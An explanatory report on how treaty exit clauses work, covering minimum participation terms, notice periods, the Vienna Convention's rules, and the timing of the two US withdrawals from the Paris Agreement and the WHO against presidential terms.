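# Withdrawal notice periods and minimum participation terms in treaties

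## How treaties regulate leaving

The great majority of treaties contain an article, called the exit clause, on how a member may leave. Lawyers call leaving "withdrawal" or "denunciation", with no difference in meaning. A state that follows the exit clause acts lawfully and needs no other member's consent. It sends a formal notice to the depositary, the official or body (often the UN Secretary-General) that receives treaty notices and tells the other members, and its membership ends some time later. The clause can require a waiting period before the state may send the notice, after it sends it, or both.

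Withdrawal from treaties and international organisations is uncommon but routine. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority in 2026, counted 387 voluntary withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, and about half of the states that left later returned. They found that populist leaders complain more about such organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate. The United States may be becoming an exception. In January 2026 President Trump announced departures from 66 international institutions. Only six of these are formal organisations by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, but the country had never before left more than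 two such organisations in one year.

When a state leaves a treaty that only sets common rules, the other members can often carry on. Members that share a laboratory, a budget and a staff have more to lose from a departure. Elections make this risk recur, because a new government can inherit a project it would never have joined. A hostile government here means one that takes office in a member state and wants to end its participation. The question is whether the delay in an exit clause can outlast that government, so that the next one finds the state still a member and cancels the notice. The Paris Agreement, the World Health Organization, the International Criminal Court, the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER and the treaties that protect foreign investors all offer evidence. People who draft treaties for joint AI projects face the same problem when they choose their delays.

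### The parts of an exit clause

A minimum participation term is a period after joining, or after the treaty starts, during which a member may not give notice of withdrawal. The notice period runs from the formal notice to the effective date, when membership legally ends.

A minimum participation term delays withdrawal only in a treaty's early years, while a notice period delays it whenever a state decides to leave. Suppose a treaty starts in January 2030, bars states from giving notice for the first five years, and requires one year's notice after that. A government that takes office in January 2031 cannot give notice until 2035 or leave until 2036. A government that takes office in January 2040 can give notice the same day and leave in January 2041.

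Helfer also found that some treaties count the minimum term from the treaty's entry into force, while others count it from each state's own ratification, its formal act of joining. In the example, a state that joins in 2036 is bound until 2041 if the term runs from ratification, but the term has already expired if it runs from the treaty's entry into force.

Under most clauses, a withdrawal takes effect a set number of months after notice, and some clauses then postpone it to the end of a calendar or budget year. A clause can also tie the date to an event. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of war victims, a withdrawal normally takes effect after one year, but a state at war remains a party until peace is concluded and protected persons have been released and repatriated.

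Most treaties do not restrict the grounds for leaving. According to Helfer, the typical notice is a stylised letter of two or three paragraphs that gives no reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Under the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, the United States or the Soviet Union could leave only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to tell the other side what those events were. But the departing state was the sole judge of whether they had occurred, so in effect it only had to explain why it was leaving.

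Finally, some treaties impose surviving obligations, which are duties that continue after a member leaves, such as paying a share of construction costs. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, which never entered into force, provided that operators' liability for accidents would continue for a set period after the convention itself ended.

Drafters combine these parts in many ways. From the model clauses that the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization (ILO) had published for treaty negotiators, Helfer distilled six types:

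- exit at any time
- no exit for a fixed number of years
- exit only at fixed intervals
- exit on a single occasion only
- automatic exit when a state ratifies a later treaty
- silence on the subject

The most common exit clause lets a state leave after giving advance notice, sometimes only if the treaty has been in force for some years. Helfer took the variety of exit clauses as evidence that governments bargain over them. Most legal scholars had assumed that governments copied them from one treaty to the next.

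### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, provides default rules for matters a treaty does not cover. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. Under Article 42 (official English text, FCDO 1980), a state may withdraw only under the treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention. Under Article 44, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state must leave the whole treaty, so it cannot, for example, drop the article on payments and keep the one on access.

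Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may leave a treaty with an exit clause as the clause provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The remaining members can therefore waive any delay the clause imposes, and a government hostile to the treaty may try to bargain for an early release.

Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal or termination unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice. The twelve-month period comes from the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law. The Commission observed that six months' notice was usual mainly in treaties that come up for renewal, and that twelve was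 more common in treaties that run indefinitely. It chose the longer period to protect the other parties.

Leaving out an exit clause has done little to stop states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, although neither organisation then had an exit clause. All four returned within a few years. The organisations then agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation, and Helfer notes that returning states often paid part of the dues for the missing years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas know of no case in which an international organisation refused to let a member leave.

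A change of government does not give a state a faster legal way out of a treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to add that a change of policy could never qualify. The Commission left this out because it thought the definition was strict enough to exclude abusive attempts to withdraw on that ground.

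Article 68 is the most useful rule for a government that succeeds one hostile to the treaty. It lets a state revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect, and the Convention attaches no conditions. Several governments objected to this freedom while the Commission was drafting, because other members spend the notice period adjusting to the departure and a late reversal upsets their plans. The Commission replied that the reasons for encouraging revocation were "so strong" that the freedom should be general. Members can allow for a possible reversal in their preparations, and a treaty can set a different rule. Revoking the notice keeps membership unbroken, whereas a state that rejoins after the effective date may need fresh approval at home and acceptance by the other members, possibly on worse terms.

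Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines what a state still owes after it withdraws. The state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but it keeps the rights and obligations that performance had already created. It must therefore still pay contributions that fell due before that date. The other members would find it much harder to claim money they were only expecting in later years. Britain's departure from the European Union led to a dispute of this kind, and the journalist Alex Barker put the "Brexit bill" at €60 billion in 2017. If a project needs a departing member's money to finish a building, its treaty should state that the member still owes it.

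Under Article 55, unless a treaty provides otherwise, it does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

### Why treaties make leaving slow

According to the International Law Commission, notice periods are meant to warn the other parties and give them time to take whatever steps the departure makes necessary. For a shared facility, these might include finding replacement money, reassigning staff or cutting the design to fit a smaller budget.

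Scholars of treaty design put more weight on deterrence. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States promise more, and more of them join, if they can leave a treaty that turns out badly for them. But once the treaty is in force, the same clause tempts members to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Partners who expect this contribute less to the joint effort. A delay weakens the temptation, since a state that must keep contributing for another two years gains little from a sudden decision to leave. If the terms are too strict, though, some states will refuse to join, and others will break the treaty when it becomes harder to comply with.

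That last possibility is why Helfer stresses the difference between exit and breach. A state that leaves by the rules commits no violation, so the others have no legal ground to retaliate. A state that stops paying during the notice period, or leaves without meeting the conditions, is still a member and is in breach. The delay therefore legally obliges a state to keep performing, but few treaties outside trade carry a credible threat of financial penalties.

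Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, reports the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's finding that longer notice periods are more likely in treaties that address enforcement problems, where each member is tempted to cheat while the others comply. She also found that longer minimum participation terms, which delay when a member may give notice, are more likely in treaties that address commitment problems, where a government cannot be sure it will later want to keep its promise. One such problem is that a later government may be hostile to the treaty. On this evidence, treaty makers who worry about their successors have tended to use minimum participation terms.

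Notice periods also give states time to change their minds. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that two-thirds of withdrawals from international organisations are meant to negotiate some change, and in those cases the notice period also serves as a bargaining period. The United States used it this way in the 1970s, when it gave the ILO two years' notice in protest at what it saw as the organisation's politicisation. Helfer's accounts of the outcome conflict. In his 2019 lecture, he says the ILO changed its policies in time and the United States stayed, but in his 2005 article, he says it left and later rejoined. The 2005 account is correct, since American membership lapsed in 1977 and resumed in 1980. The two years of notice did not produce a settlement, though they may have helped prepare the way for one.

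It is hard to establish how often a notice period changes a government's mind. Helfer's count of 1,547 withdrawals excludes notices that states revoked before they took effect, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. A government that only wants to leave has no reason to bargain with the other members. In that case, the notice period can prevent withdrawal only if it lasts until another government takes office. The Commission did not mention this use in its commentary on revocation.

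### Who gives the notice

Under Article 67 of the Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign the instrument of withdrawal without proving their authority to do so. The International Law Commission stressed that a public declaration, at whatever level, is no substitute for the formal act of withdrawal, so the notice period does not start when a leader announces an exit in a speech or at a press conference.

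Domestic law on withdrawal varies more. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions contain rules on leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. In most of the remaining countries, the executive has acted alone. In the United States, the conventional view is that the president may withdraw without Congress, even from a treaty that needed a two-thirds Senate vote, if the withdrawal complies with international law, though critics still contest this.

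The notice period gives courts and parliaments a chance to object. President Carter announced on 15 December 1978 that the defence treaty with Taiwan would end on 1 January 1980, and opponents sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case as unsuitable for judges to decide on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended. South African judges were more willing to intervene. Their government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. The High Court held in February 2017 that the government had needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice in March. Helfer argues that if ministers had ignored the ruling, South Africa's membership would still have ended under international law in October 2017, whatever its constitution required.

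### The date that counts

Because the executive has the power to give notice of withdrawal, it can also revoke that notice, but an election winner can do neither before taking office. An exit clause's margin is the number of days from when the next government takes office to when the withdrawal takes effect. If the margin is positive, the next government can still revoke the notice.

A hypothetical American president who is hostile to a joint project takes office on 20 January 2029 and loses the November 2032 election. Two versions of the treaty each have a one-year notice period, but their minimum participation terms end three months apart.

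| Date | Term ends 1 December 2031 | Term ends 1 March 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2031 | President gives notice | Too early for notice |
| 1 March 2032 | Notice period running | President gives notice |
| 2 November 2032 | Voters elect an opponent | Voters elect an opponent |
| 1 December 2032 | Membership ends | Notice period running |
| 20 January 2033 | New president can only seek re-entry | New president can revoke the notice |
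| 1 March 2033 | – | Membership would end |
| Margin | −50 days | +40 days |

Under both versions, well before membership ends, the voters have chosen a president who wants to stay. Under the version with the earlier date this does not help, because the old president still has the power to sign for eleven weeks after the election. In parliamentary systems the handover is often quicker, but governments can fall early or call elections when it suits them, which makes the margin harder to plan.

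With a positive margin, the next government can revoke the withdrawal before it takes effect, but only if it wants the project and sends the revocation in time. If the hostile government wins re-election, the withdrawal goes ahead. With a negative margin, even a friendly successor takes office too late to revoke. The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, for example, took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election and 77 days before the new president took office.

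## The Paris Agreement: two American withdrawals under one clause

The Paris Agreement is the climate treaty that nearly 200 states adopted in December 2015. Its members aim to keep global warming well below 2°C, and each chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. The United States has left the Agreement twice under the same exit clause, both times while Donald Trump was president. The first withdrawal took effect 1,384 days into his first term, and the second took effect 372 days into his second.

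### The arithmetic of Article 28

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a member may give notice of withdrawal "at any time after three years" of membership. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, receives the notice, or on a later date specified in it. The United Nations (2025) reprinted both rules when it informed the other members of the second American withdrawal. Under the same article, a state that leaves the parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. Only UNFCCC members may join the Paris Agreement.

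A minimum participation term of three years and a notice period of one year add up to four years, the length of an American presidential term. The Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. In a legal note that October, C2ES (2016), an American climate policy institute, calculated that the United States could give notice from 4 November 2019 and leave on 4 November 2020. When Trump took office on 20 January 2017, 77 days of the four years had passed, so the earliest exit date fell 77 days before the end of his term.

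A four-year delay will nearly always end before the next president's four-year term does, because the delay normally starts while the government that joined is still in office. The Agreement enters into force for a new member thirty days after it joins, so the delay could start after the handover only if a government joined in its last month.

### The first exit

The United States signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016 and deposited its acceptance on 3 September. President Obama joined by executive agreement, without asking Congress. Four days after the Agreement entered into force, American voters elected Trump, who had promised to "cancel" it.

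Two days after the election, Fortune (2016) reported that lawyers saw a faster way to leave the Paris Agreement. One year's notice under the climate convention would take the United States out of both treaties, and the country had belonged to the convention since the 1990s, so the convention's minimum participation term had long expired. If Trump had sent that notice on his first day, the United States would have left the Paris Agreement in January 2018, almost three years earlier than Article 28 allowed. His transition team was looking for quick ways out, according to another Fortune (2016) report.

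The government did not take a faster route out of the Agreement. Sue Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer until early 2017 and one of the Agreement's negotiators, writes in *Trump vs. International Law* (2018) that some people inside and outside the government wanted to leave, while others wanted to stay with Obama's target or a weaker one. Still others wanted to send the Agreement to the Senate, presumably expecting a rejection. Those who wanted to leave disagreed about whether to follow Article 28, withdraw through the convention or simply leave at once. Many observers thought the obvious solution was to stay and change the target, which the Agreement permits and which would have kept the campaign promise. In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Biniaz recalled that some officials had wanted to leave both treaties and others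 neither, so leaving only the Paris Agreement was the compromise.

Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017. On 4 August his government wrote to the United Nations that it intended to leave, but the letter had no legal effect because the minimum participation term still had more than two years to run. The government gave formal notice on 4 November 2019, the first permitted day. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed the "unfair economic burden" of the American pledges. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost.

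As Biniaz (2019) pointed out in *The Paris Agreement*, any American government could have revoked the notice during the notice year. President Biden took office 77 days after the withdrawal took effect, so he could no longer revoke the notice. He signed a new acceptance on his first day, and after the 30-day waiting period for new members, the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021. It had been out for 107 days.

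*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024), a study of exit clauses, argues that the clause "essentially muted" the effect of the withdrawal on the Agreement. That is fair as a description of legal membership, but the absence was short partly because Biden won the election and the re-entry rules let him rejoin without a Senate vote or the other members' consent. If Trump had won a second consecutive term, the same clause would have left the United States outside for at least four more years.

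It is also unclear how far the clause constrained Trump. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, a 2020 report in the American Journal of International Law, attributes the timing of the notice to Article 28, and Energy Monitor observed that the government had chosen the slowest available route. The government would not have waited three years if it had cared nothing for the rules, but the rules still let it complete the withdrawal within its own term.

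Biniaz asked what would have happened if the Agreement had barred notice of withdrawal for four years instead of three. The government could not have been sure of completing the withdrawal, but she doubts that it would have felt constrained by the rule. She thinks it would more likely have left by withdrawing from the climate convention, or simply announced that it was out. An immediate exit would have been very hard to defend legally, because the government would have had to argue that Obama plainly lacked authority to join and that other states should have noticed. She did not expect the prospect of foreign criticism to stop the government.

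This is speculation by a lawyer who had left government before the decision and thought the withdrawal was a mistake. But leaving the convention was a faster way out of the agreement, and Trump showed in 2026 that he was willing to give up the convention. A longer term in Article 28 would have achieved little while the parent treaty still let a member leave both within a year.

### Whether the negotiators planned around American elections

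The first American withdrawal took effect one day after a presidential election, which looks deliberate. *Is America Actually Out of the Paris Agreement?*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, comes close to saying it was. According to NRDC, everyone at the negotiations recognised that a candidate hostile to climate action might win power, in the United States or elsewhere. The negotiators therefore set a four-year timeline to protect the Agreement from impulsive governments, and they were willing to shape the text around American interests. NRDC quotes no negotiator on this point.

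When the United Nations (2026) announced the American withdrawal from the climate convention, it quoted the convention's exit clause, Article 25. The first two paragraphs of Article 28 of the Paris Agreement repeat that clause almost word for word. The three-year wait and one-year notice period therefore date from 1992, more than two decades before a Trump presidency was a concern. Helfer's finding that governments bargain over exit clauses may hold in general, but here the negotiators seem to have reused an older text.

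Negotiators seem to have agreed on the withdrawal article without much argument. They put disputed wording in square brackets, and the UNFCCC's *Draft Agreement 9 Dec 2015* (2015), dated three days before adoption, had none in that article. The article on entry into force still had brackets, including some around a phrase that would have prevented the Agreement from entering into force before 1 January 2020. If the final text had included that phrase, the first withdrawal notice could have been given on 1 January 2023 and the first exit could have taken effect on 1 January 2024, ten months before a US presidential election.

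The negotiators dropped the phrase, so the starting date depended on how quickly states joined. Nobody in December 2015 could have known that it would be 4 November 2016. "The date is a coincidence," according to a 2020 public radio report, WABE's *U.S. Emission Reductions Slowed After Trump Pulled Out Of Paris Accord*. NRDC may still be right that negotiators valued a slow exit, since they could have shortened the old clause and did not. But the evidence suggests that they did not intend to match the American calendar, and a drafter trying to do so would presumably have chosen a date after the inauguration.

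### American conduct before the first exit

The United States remained a member for more than three years after Trump's announcement, but the Agreement required little of it in that time. Members must prepare, communicate and maintain a target and report on their progress, but they do not have to meet the target. A government could therefore abandon its climate policy without breaching the treaty.

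In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States was "ceasing all implementation" of the Agreement. Obama had pledged to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Trump's administration rolled back limits on emissions from cars, trucks and power plants. Andrew Light, a former State Department climate official, told reporters in 2020 that the country was heading for a cut of about 17 per cent, and that Obama's policies would have brought it to the low twenties, still short of the target. Light credited local governments and companies with much of the remaining reduction. By the time the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal, the governors of 25 states had also promised to continue climate action.

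Trump also ended American contributions to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, on the day he announced the withdrawal. The United States had paid $1 billion into the fund and pledged $2 billion more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Leaving the Paris Agreement* (2017). The Agreement obliges developed countries to provide climate finance but does not fix any country's share, so the other members could not claim the unpaid money as a debt.

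American diplomats still attended the meetings and worked on the detailed rules for applying the Agreement, which the members completed in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. NRDC reported that China and the United States were leading the talks on how countries would report their emissions. The United States had long wanted stricter reporting by developing countries, and it welcomed the result as "a significant step toward holding our economic competitors accountable". At the same meeting, it repeated in a statement that it would leave unless it found better terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Implications of U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019).

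The United States thus helped write rules that it did not expect to follow. The harm was probably small, because the administration that was withdrawing wanted roughly what its predecessor had wanted on reporting. In a project where members vote on budgets or on access to sensitive technology, the other members might object more to the participation of a member that has announced it is leaving.

The delay also gave both sides time to bargain, but little came of it. Trump had said he would negotiate to re-enter the Agreement or join a new one. According to Biniaz, by May 2019 the Trump administration had still not explained which terms it wanted, while several key countries had called the Agreement irreversible. As of November 2019, NRDC had found no evidence that the president had even made a phone call about it.

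No other state followed the United States out, but some governments reduced their efforts well before the withdrawal took effect. Nick Mabey, the head of the environmental group E3G, doubted that Japan would have financed so many coal plants if the United States had stayed. In 2020, when the United States was still legally a member, Mauro Petriccione, who ran the European Commission's climate department, said that the EU had been persuading other countries and finding resources for them on its own "since the US walked out". He dated the American departure from the announcement, so in his account the notice period delayed only the legal exit. Both men had a stake in the issue, and it is hard to separate the effect of the announcement from each country's own politics.

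### The second exit

Article 28 counts the minimum participation term from entry into force "for a Party", so a new three-year term began when the United States rejoined in February 2021. It ended on 19 February 2024. Biden, who had no wish to leave, was president throughout. By the 2024 election, only the one-year notice period remained, and E&E News had warned during the campaign that Trump could withdraw faster than in his first term if he returned to office.

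Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order directed the American ambassador to the United Nations to give notice (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*, 2025). The depositary received the notice on 27 January 2025, and American membership ended a year later. The table compares the two withdrawals with the American exit from the climate convention, which is still pending. Its dates for the next president assume that Trump serves his full term.

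| | Paris, first exit | Paris, second exit | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest permitted notice | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 | 1997 |
| Trump takes office | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 |
| Date of notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Effective date | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| Days from taking office to effective date | 1,384 | 372 | 768 |
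| Next president takes office | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2029 | 20 January 2029 |
| Margin | −77 days | −1,089 days | −693 days |

The first minimum participation term began just before Trump took office and delayed his notice of withdrawal for almost three years. The second began just after Biden took office and expired before Trump returned, so it did not delay the second withdrawal. Biden could have extended the protection into Trump's second term by rejoining later, but he would have had to stay outside a treaty he supported. If he had waited until September 2024, for example, Trump could have given notice in September 2027 and left in September 2028, still before the next inauguration.

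The United States was in compliance with its key duties when it gave its second notice, according to Woodwell Climate's *Five things to know about the U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*. Under Biden, it had promised in 2021 to cut emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030, according to the timeline of the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In December 2024, weeks before the change of administration, it submitted a further target and a progress report. A departing government can thus file the required documents before its successor takes office, and the successor can then do very little during the notice year without an obvious breach.

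American officials attended the climate talks throughout Trump's first term, but in 2025 the government largely disengaged. It stayed away from that year's climate summit, COP30, in Belém, Brazil, in November, as The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reported. The United States was still a member then, and it kept its vote, its right to nominate people to the Agreement's committees and its access to emissions trading under the Agreement until the withdrawal took effect two months later.

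The exit clause was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference in conduct. Biniaz points to the government itself. In the first term, officials disagreed about climate policy, and an American team kept working on it even after the withdrawal was announced. She sees no such disagreement in the second term. Large companies, some of which had publicly urged Trump to stay in 2017, were also much quieter by then. Officials can therefore choose not to take part even while a notice period keeps their country in the treaty.

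### Leaving the parent convention

Trump's order of January 2025 called for withdrawal from any agreement or commitment under the climate convention. The notice submitted a week later covered only the Paris Agreement, as the lawyers Markowitz, Cassady and Chapman (2025) noted in *U.S. Submits Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*. On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the convention, one of 66 institutions he was leaving. The depositary received the notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Until then the United States remains a party to the convention and Trump could still revoke the notice. His successor will take office 693 days after the withdrawal takes effect, too late to revoke it.

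The convention requires little of its members beyond general duties and an annual conference, and its aim on emissions is non-binding. It does require them to report emissions, which is why NRDC could assure its readers in 2017 that American reports would continue after the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The American duty to report will end in 2027.

Biniaz suggests that one of several possible reasons for leaving the convention was to make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement. She has heard that some people in the government disliked how quickly Biden had "slipped back" into the Agreement in 2021. Only members of the convention can belong to the Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first.

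Under international law, rejoining the convention first is a small extra step. A state becomes a member again 90 days after it deposits its instrument, and it can join the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 could bring the United States back into the convention on 20 April and into the Agreement on 20 May. By then the country would have been outside the Agreement for 1,209 days, compared with 107 days after the first withdrawal.

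The larger obstacle may be American law. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the convention went through the Senate, which approved it in 1992 almost unanimously and by voice vote. A new approval would need 67 of the 100 senators, which looks out of reach for a climate treaty today. Biniaz sees two ways around this. Congress could authorise the president to rejoin by an ordinary law, which needs both chambers but may be easier to get than a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Or a president could rely on the Senate's 1992 approval, on the theory that it never expired.

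Biniaz developed the second idea from American membership of the International Labour Organization and UNESCO. In each case a statute authorised the president to join, one president joined, a later one left and a third returned under the same statute, and nobody objected. Biniaz argues that a Senate approval may work in the same way, because it permits a president to join without obliging him to. If a president can withdraw from a treaty on his own authority because joining was his choice, his successor can rejoin under the original approval. The law professor Jean Galbraith expanded Biniaz's two-page suggestion into an article of about a hundred pages.

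The argument has weaknesses, some of which Biniaz concedes. A Senate approval is not a statute, and a treaty that had changed materially since 1992 might need fresh consent, though she does not think the convention has changed that much. Other scholars argue that because the president needs Senate approval to join a treaty, he also needs it to leave, which would make the American withdrawal itself unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to settle that question in the Taiwan case, and Biniaz and her interviewer, the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman, both expect it to stay out of such disputes. If it does, a president who rejoined relying on the 1992 vote might well succeed because no court would stop him. The Senate could try to cancel the 1992 approval, but Biniaz assumes that this too would take 67 votes.

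Law professor Dan Farber has suggested that the United States might not need to belong to the convention to play a role in the Paris Agreement, according to the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). The United States could send observers or cooperate informally, but full membership is harder to reconcile with the Agreement's text. The Agreement is open only to members of the convention and treats any party that leaves the convention as having left the Agreement too.

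Unless Trump revokes the notice before 27 February 2027, rejoining without a new vote in Congress would rely on a legal theory that no president has yet applied to a Senate-approved treaty.

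## The World Health Organization: one notice cancelled, one completed

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has no exit clause, but Donald Trump has twice given notice of American withdrawal, in July 2020 and in January 2025. Joe Biden cancelled the first notice with 167 days left. The second ran its full year, and the American government has considered itself out of the organisation since 22 January 2026. The WHO has not accepted that the United States has left, because it did not pay its dues.

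### How one member wrote its own exit clause

The drafters of the WHO constitution deliberately left out an exit clause. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus reminded members in a January 2026 report that the drafters thought the fight against disease needed an organisation to which every state belonged. According to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026), Tedros saw only one way out, for a member that finds a change to the constitution unacceptable, and that route has remained theoretical.

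In the joint resolution that authorised American membership, the U.S. Congress (1948) reserved the right to withdraw "on a one-year notice", provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year".

President Truman enclosed the resolution with the American acceptance and said he was acting subject to its terms. Joining a treaty on one's own conditions is called making a reservation, and the law on reservations was unsettled at the time. The first World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, voted unanimously on 2 July 1948 to recognise the American acceptance as valid. The British delegate remarked that nothing would be gained by denying that the acceptance came with conditions. *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* (2020), a report in the American Journal of International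 Law, concludes that the vote gives strong legal grounds for treating the American right to leave as valid. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later adopted the same procedure, requiring an organisation's competent body to accept any reservation to its founding treaty.

The depositary, too, has treated the American terms as binding. When the first notice arrived, the UN Secretary-General's spokesman, Dujarric (2020), in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization*, listed one year's notice and full payment among the conditions the Assembly had accepted. He added that the Secretary-General was checking with the WHO whether the United States met them. When the United Nations (2025) told the other members of the second notice in *United States of America*, it again took the effective date from the joint resolution.

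No other member has such a right. When the Soviet Union and six of its allies tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the Director-General replied that he could not accept their letters as withdrawals because the constitution did not provide for withdrawal. The WHO listed the seven as inactive members, but it could not make them attend or pay. They came back a few years later. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, the Assembly let them resume participation by paying a fraction of their unpaid dues, without having to rejoin.

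Argentina, which gave notice in March 2025, has no reservation to rely on. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn’t Exist* reports that Argentina appeals to the Vienna Convention's default rules for treaties without an exit clause. The drafters deliberately said nothing about withdrawal, which makes it hard to argue that they meant to let members leave. Tedros advised the members not to accept the notice as effective. In May 2026 Paraguay proposed that the Assembly recognise it, while other countries, including Germany, proposed only to take note that the UN's legal counsel had asked the WHO to clarify Argentina's status. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* summarises the compromise: the members took note of Argentina's message, said they would always welcome its cooperation and decided that "no further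 action at this stage is desirable".

### Two notices at opposite ends of a term

The joint resolution sets no minimum participation term, so a president can give notice on any day and leave a year later. Notice given in the first three years of a term takes effect before the term ends, but if a president gives notice in the fourth year, the next president takes office in time to revoke it.

Trump gave his first notice in the fourth year of his first term because his complaint arose only then. In late March 2020 he began criticising the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and what he saw as its bias towards China. He suspended American funding on 14 April. On 18 May he wrote to Tedros demanding major improvements within 30 days, but eleven days later he announced that he was ending the relationship. The notice period began on 6 July, when the government sent formal notice to the depositary, and withdrawal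 was due to take effect on 6 July 2021.

Trump lost the election in November. On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, President Biden retracted the notice in a short letter to the depositary. The United Nations passed the letter on to the other members the next day (United Nations, 2021, *United States of America*). Biden did not need a vote in Congress or the other members' consent. The same day, he applied to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because the US withdrawal from that treaty had already taken effect and could no longer be retracted.

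The second notice came at the start of a presidential term rather than near the end. Trump signed the order on the evening of his inauguration in 2025, and the government sent formal notice two days later, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The table assumes that he serves his full term.

| | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trump takes office | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Date of notice | 6 July 2020 | 22 January 2025 |
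| Days from taking office to notice | 1,263 | 2 |
| Effective date | 6 July 2021 | 22 January 2026 |
| Next president takes office | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2029 |
| Margin | +167 days | −1,094 days |
| Outcome | Biden revoked the notice | Notice ran its full year |

Trump sent both notices under the same one-year rule, so the outcomes differed because of when he sent them. If he had sent the first notice before 20 January 2020, the United States would have left the organization by the time Biden took office. The late notice would not have prevented withdrawal if Trump had won the 2020 election.

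A government can also choose when to give notice. In 2020 Trump was reacting to a pandemic that began in the last year of his term, so the one-year notice period would end after he left office. In 2025 he had already decided to withdraw when he took office, so the notice period would end well before his successor's term began.

### What the United States owed and paid

WHO members owe an assessed contribution, a fixed yearly share of the budget. Many also make voluntary contributions, which they can stop at any time. American voluntary contributions averaged about $254 million a year in the fiscal years 2012 to 2018, according to *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. The American assessed contribution for 2024 and 2025 was $130.3 million a year. The United States could therefore have complied fully with the joint resolution and still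 cut off about two-thirds of its usual funding on the day it gave notice.

At the end of July 2020, a few weeks into the first notice period, the United States owed $99 million in assessed contributions, including about $41 million from earlier years. A Reuters report carried by Thai PBS World at the time of the notice had put the debt at more than $200 million, and a payment in between might explain the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* reports that the State Department promised a one-time payment of up to $108 million in voluntary contributions to selected programmes. The law professor Jean Galbraith had warned in Just Security's *The US Cannot Withdraw from the WHO Without First Paying Its Dues* that freezing the money would obstruct withdrawal. Biden retracted the notice before anyone had to decide whether she was right.

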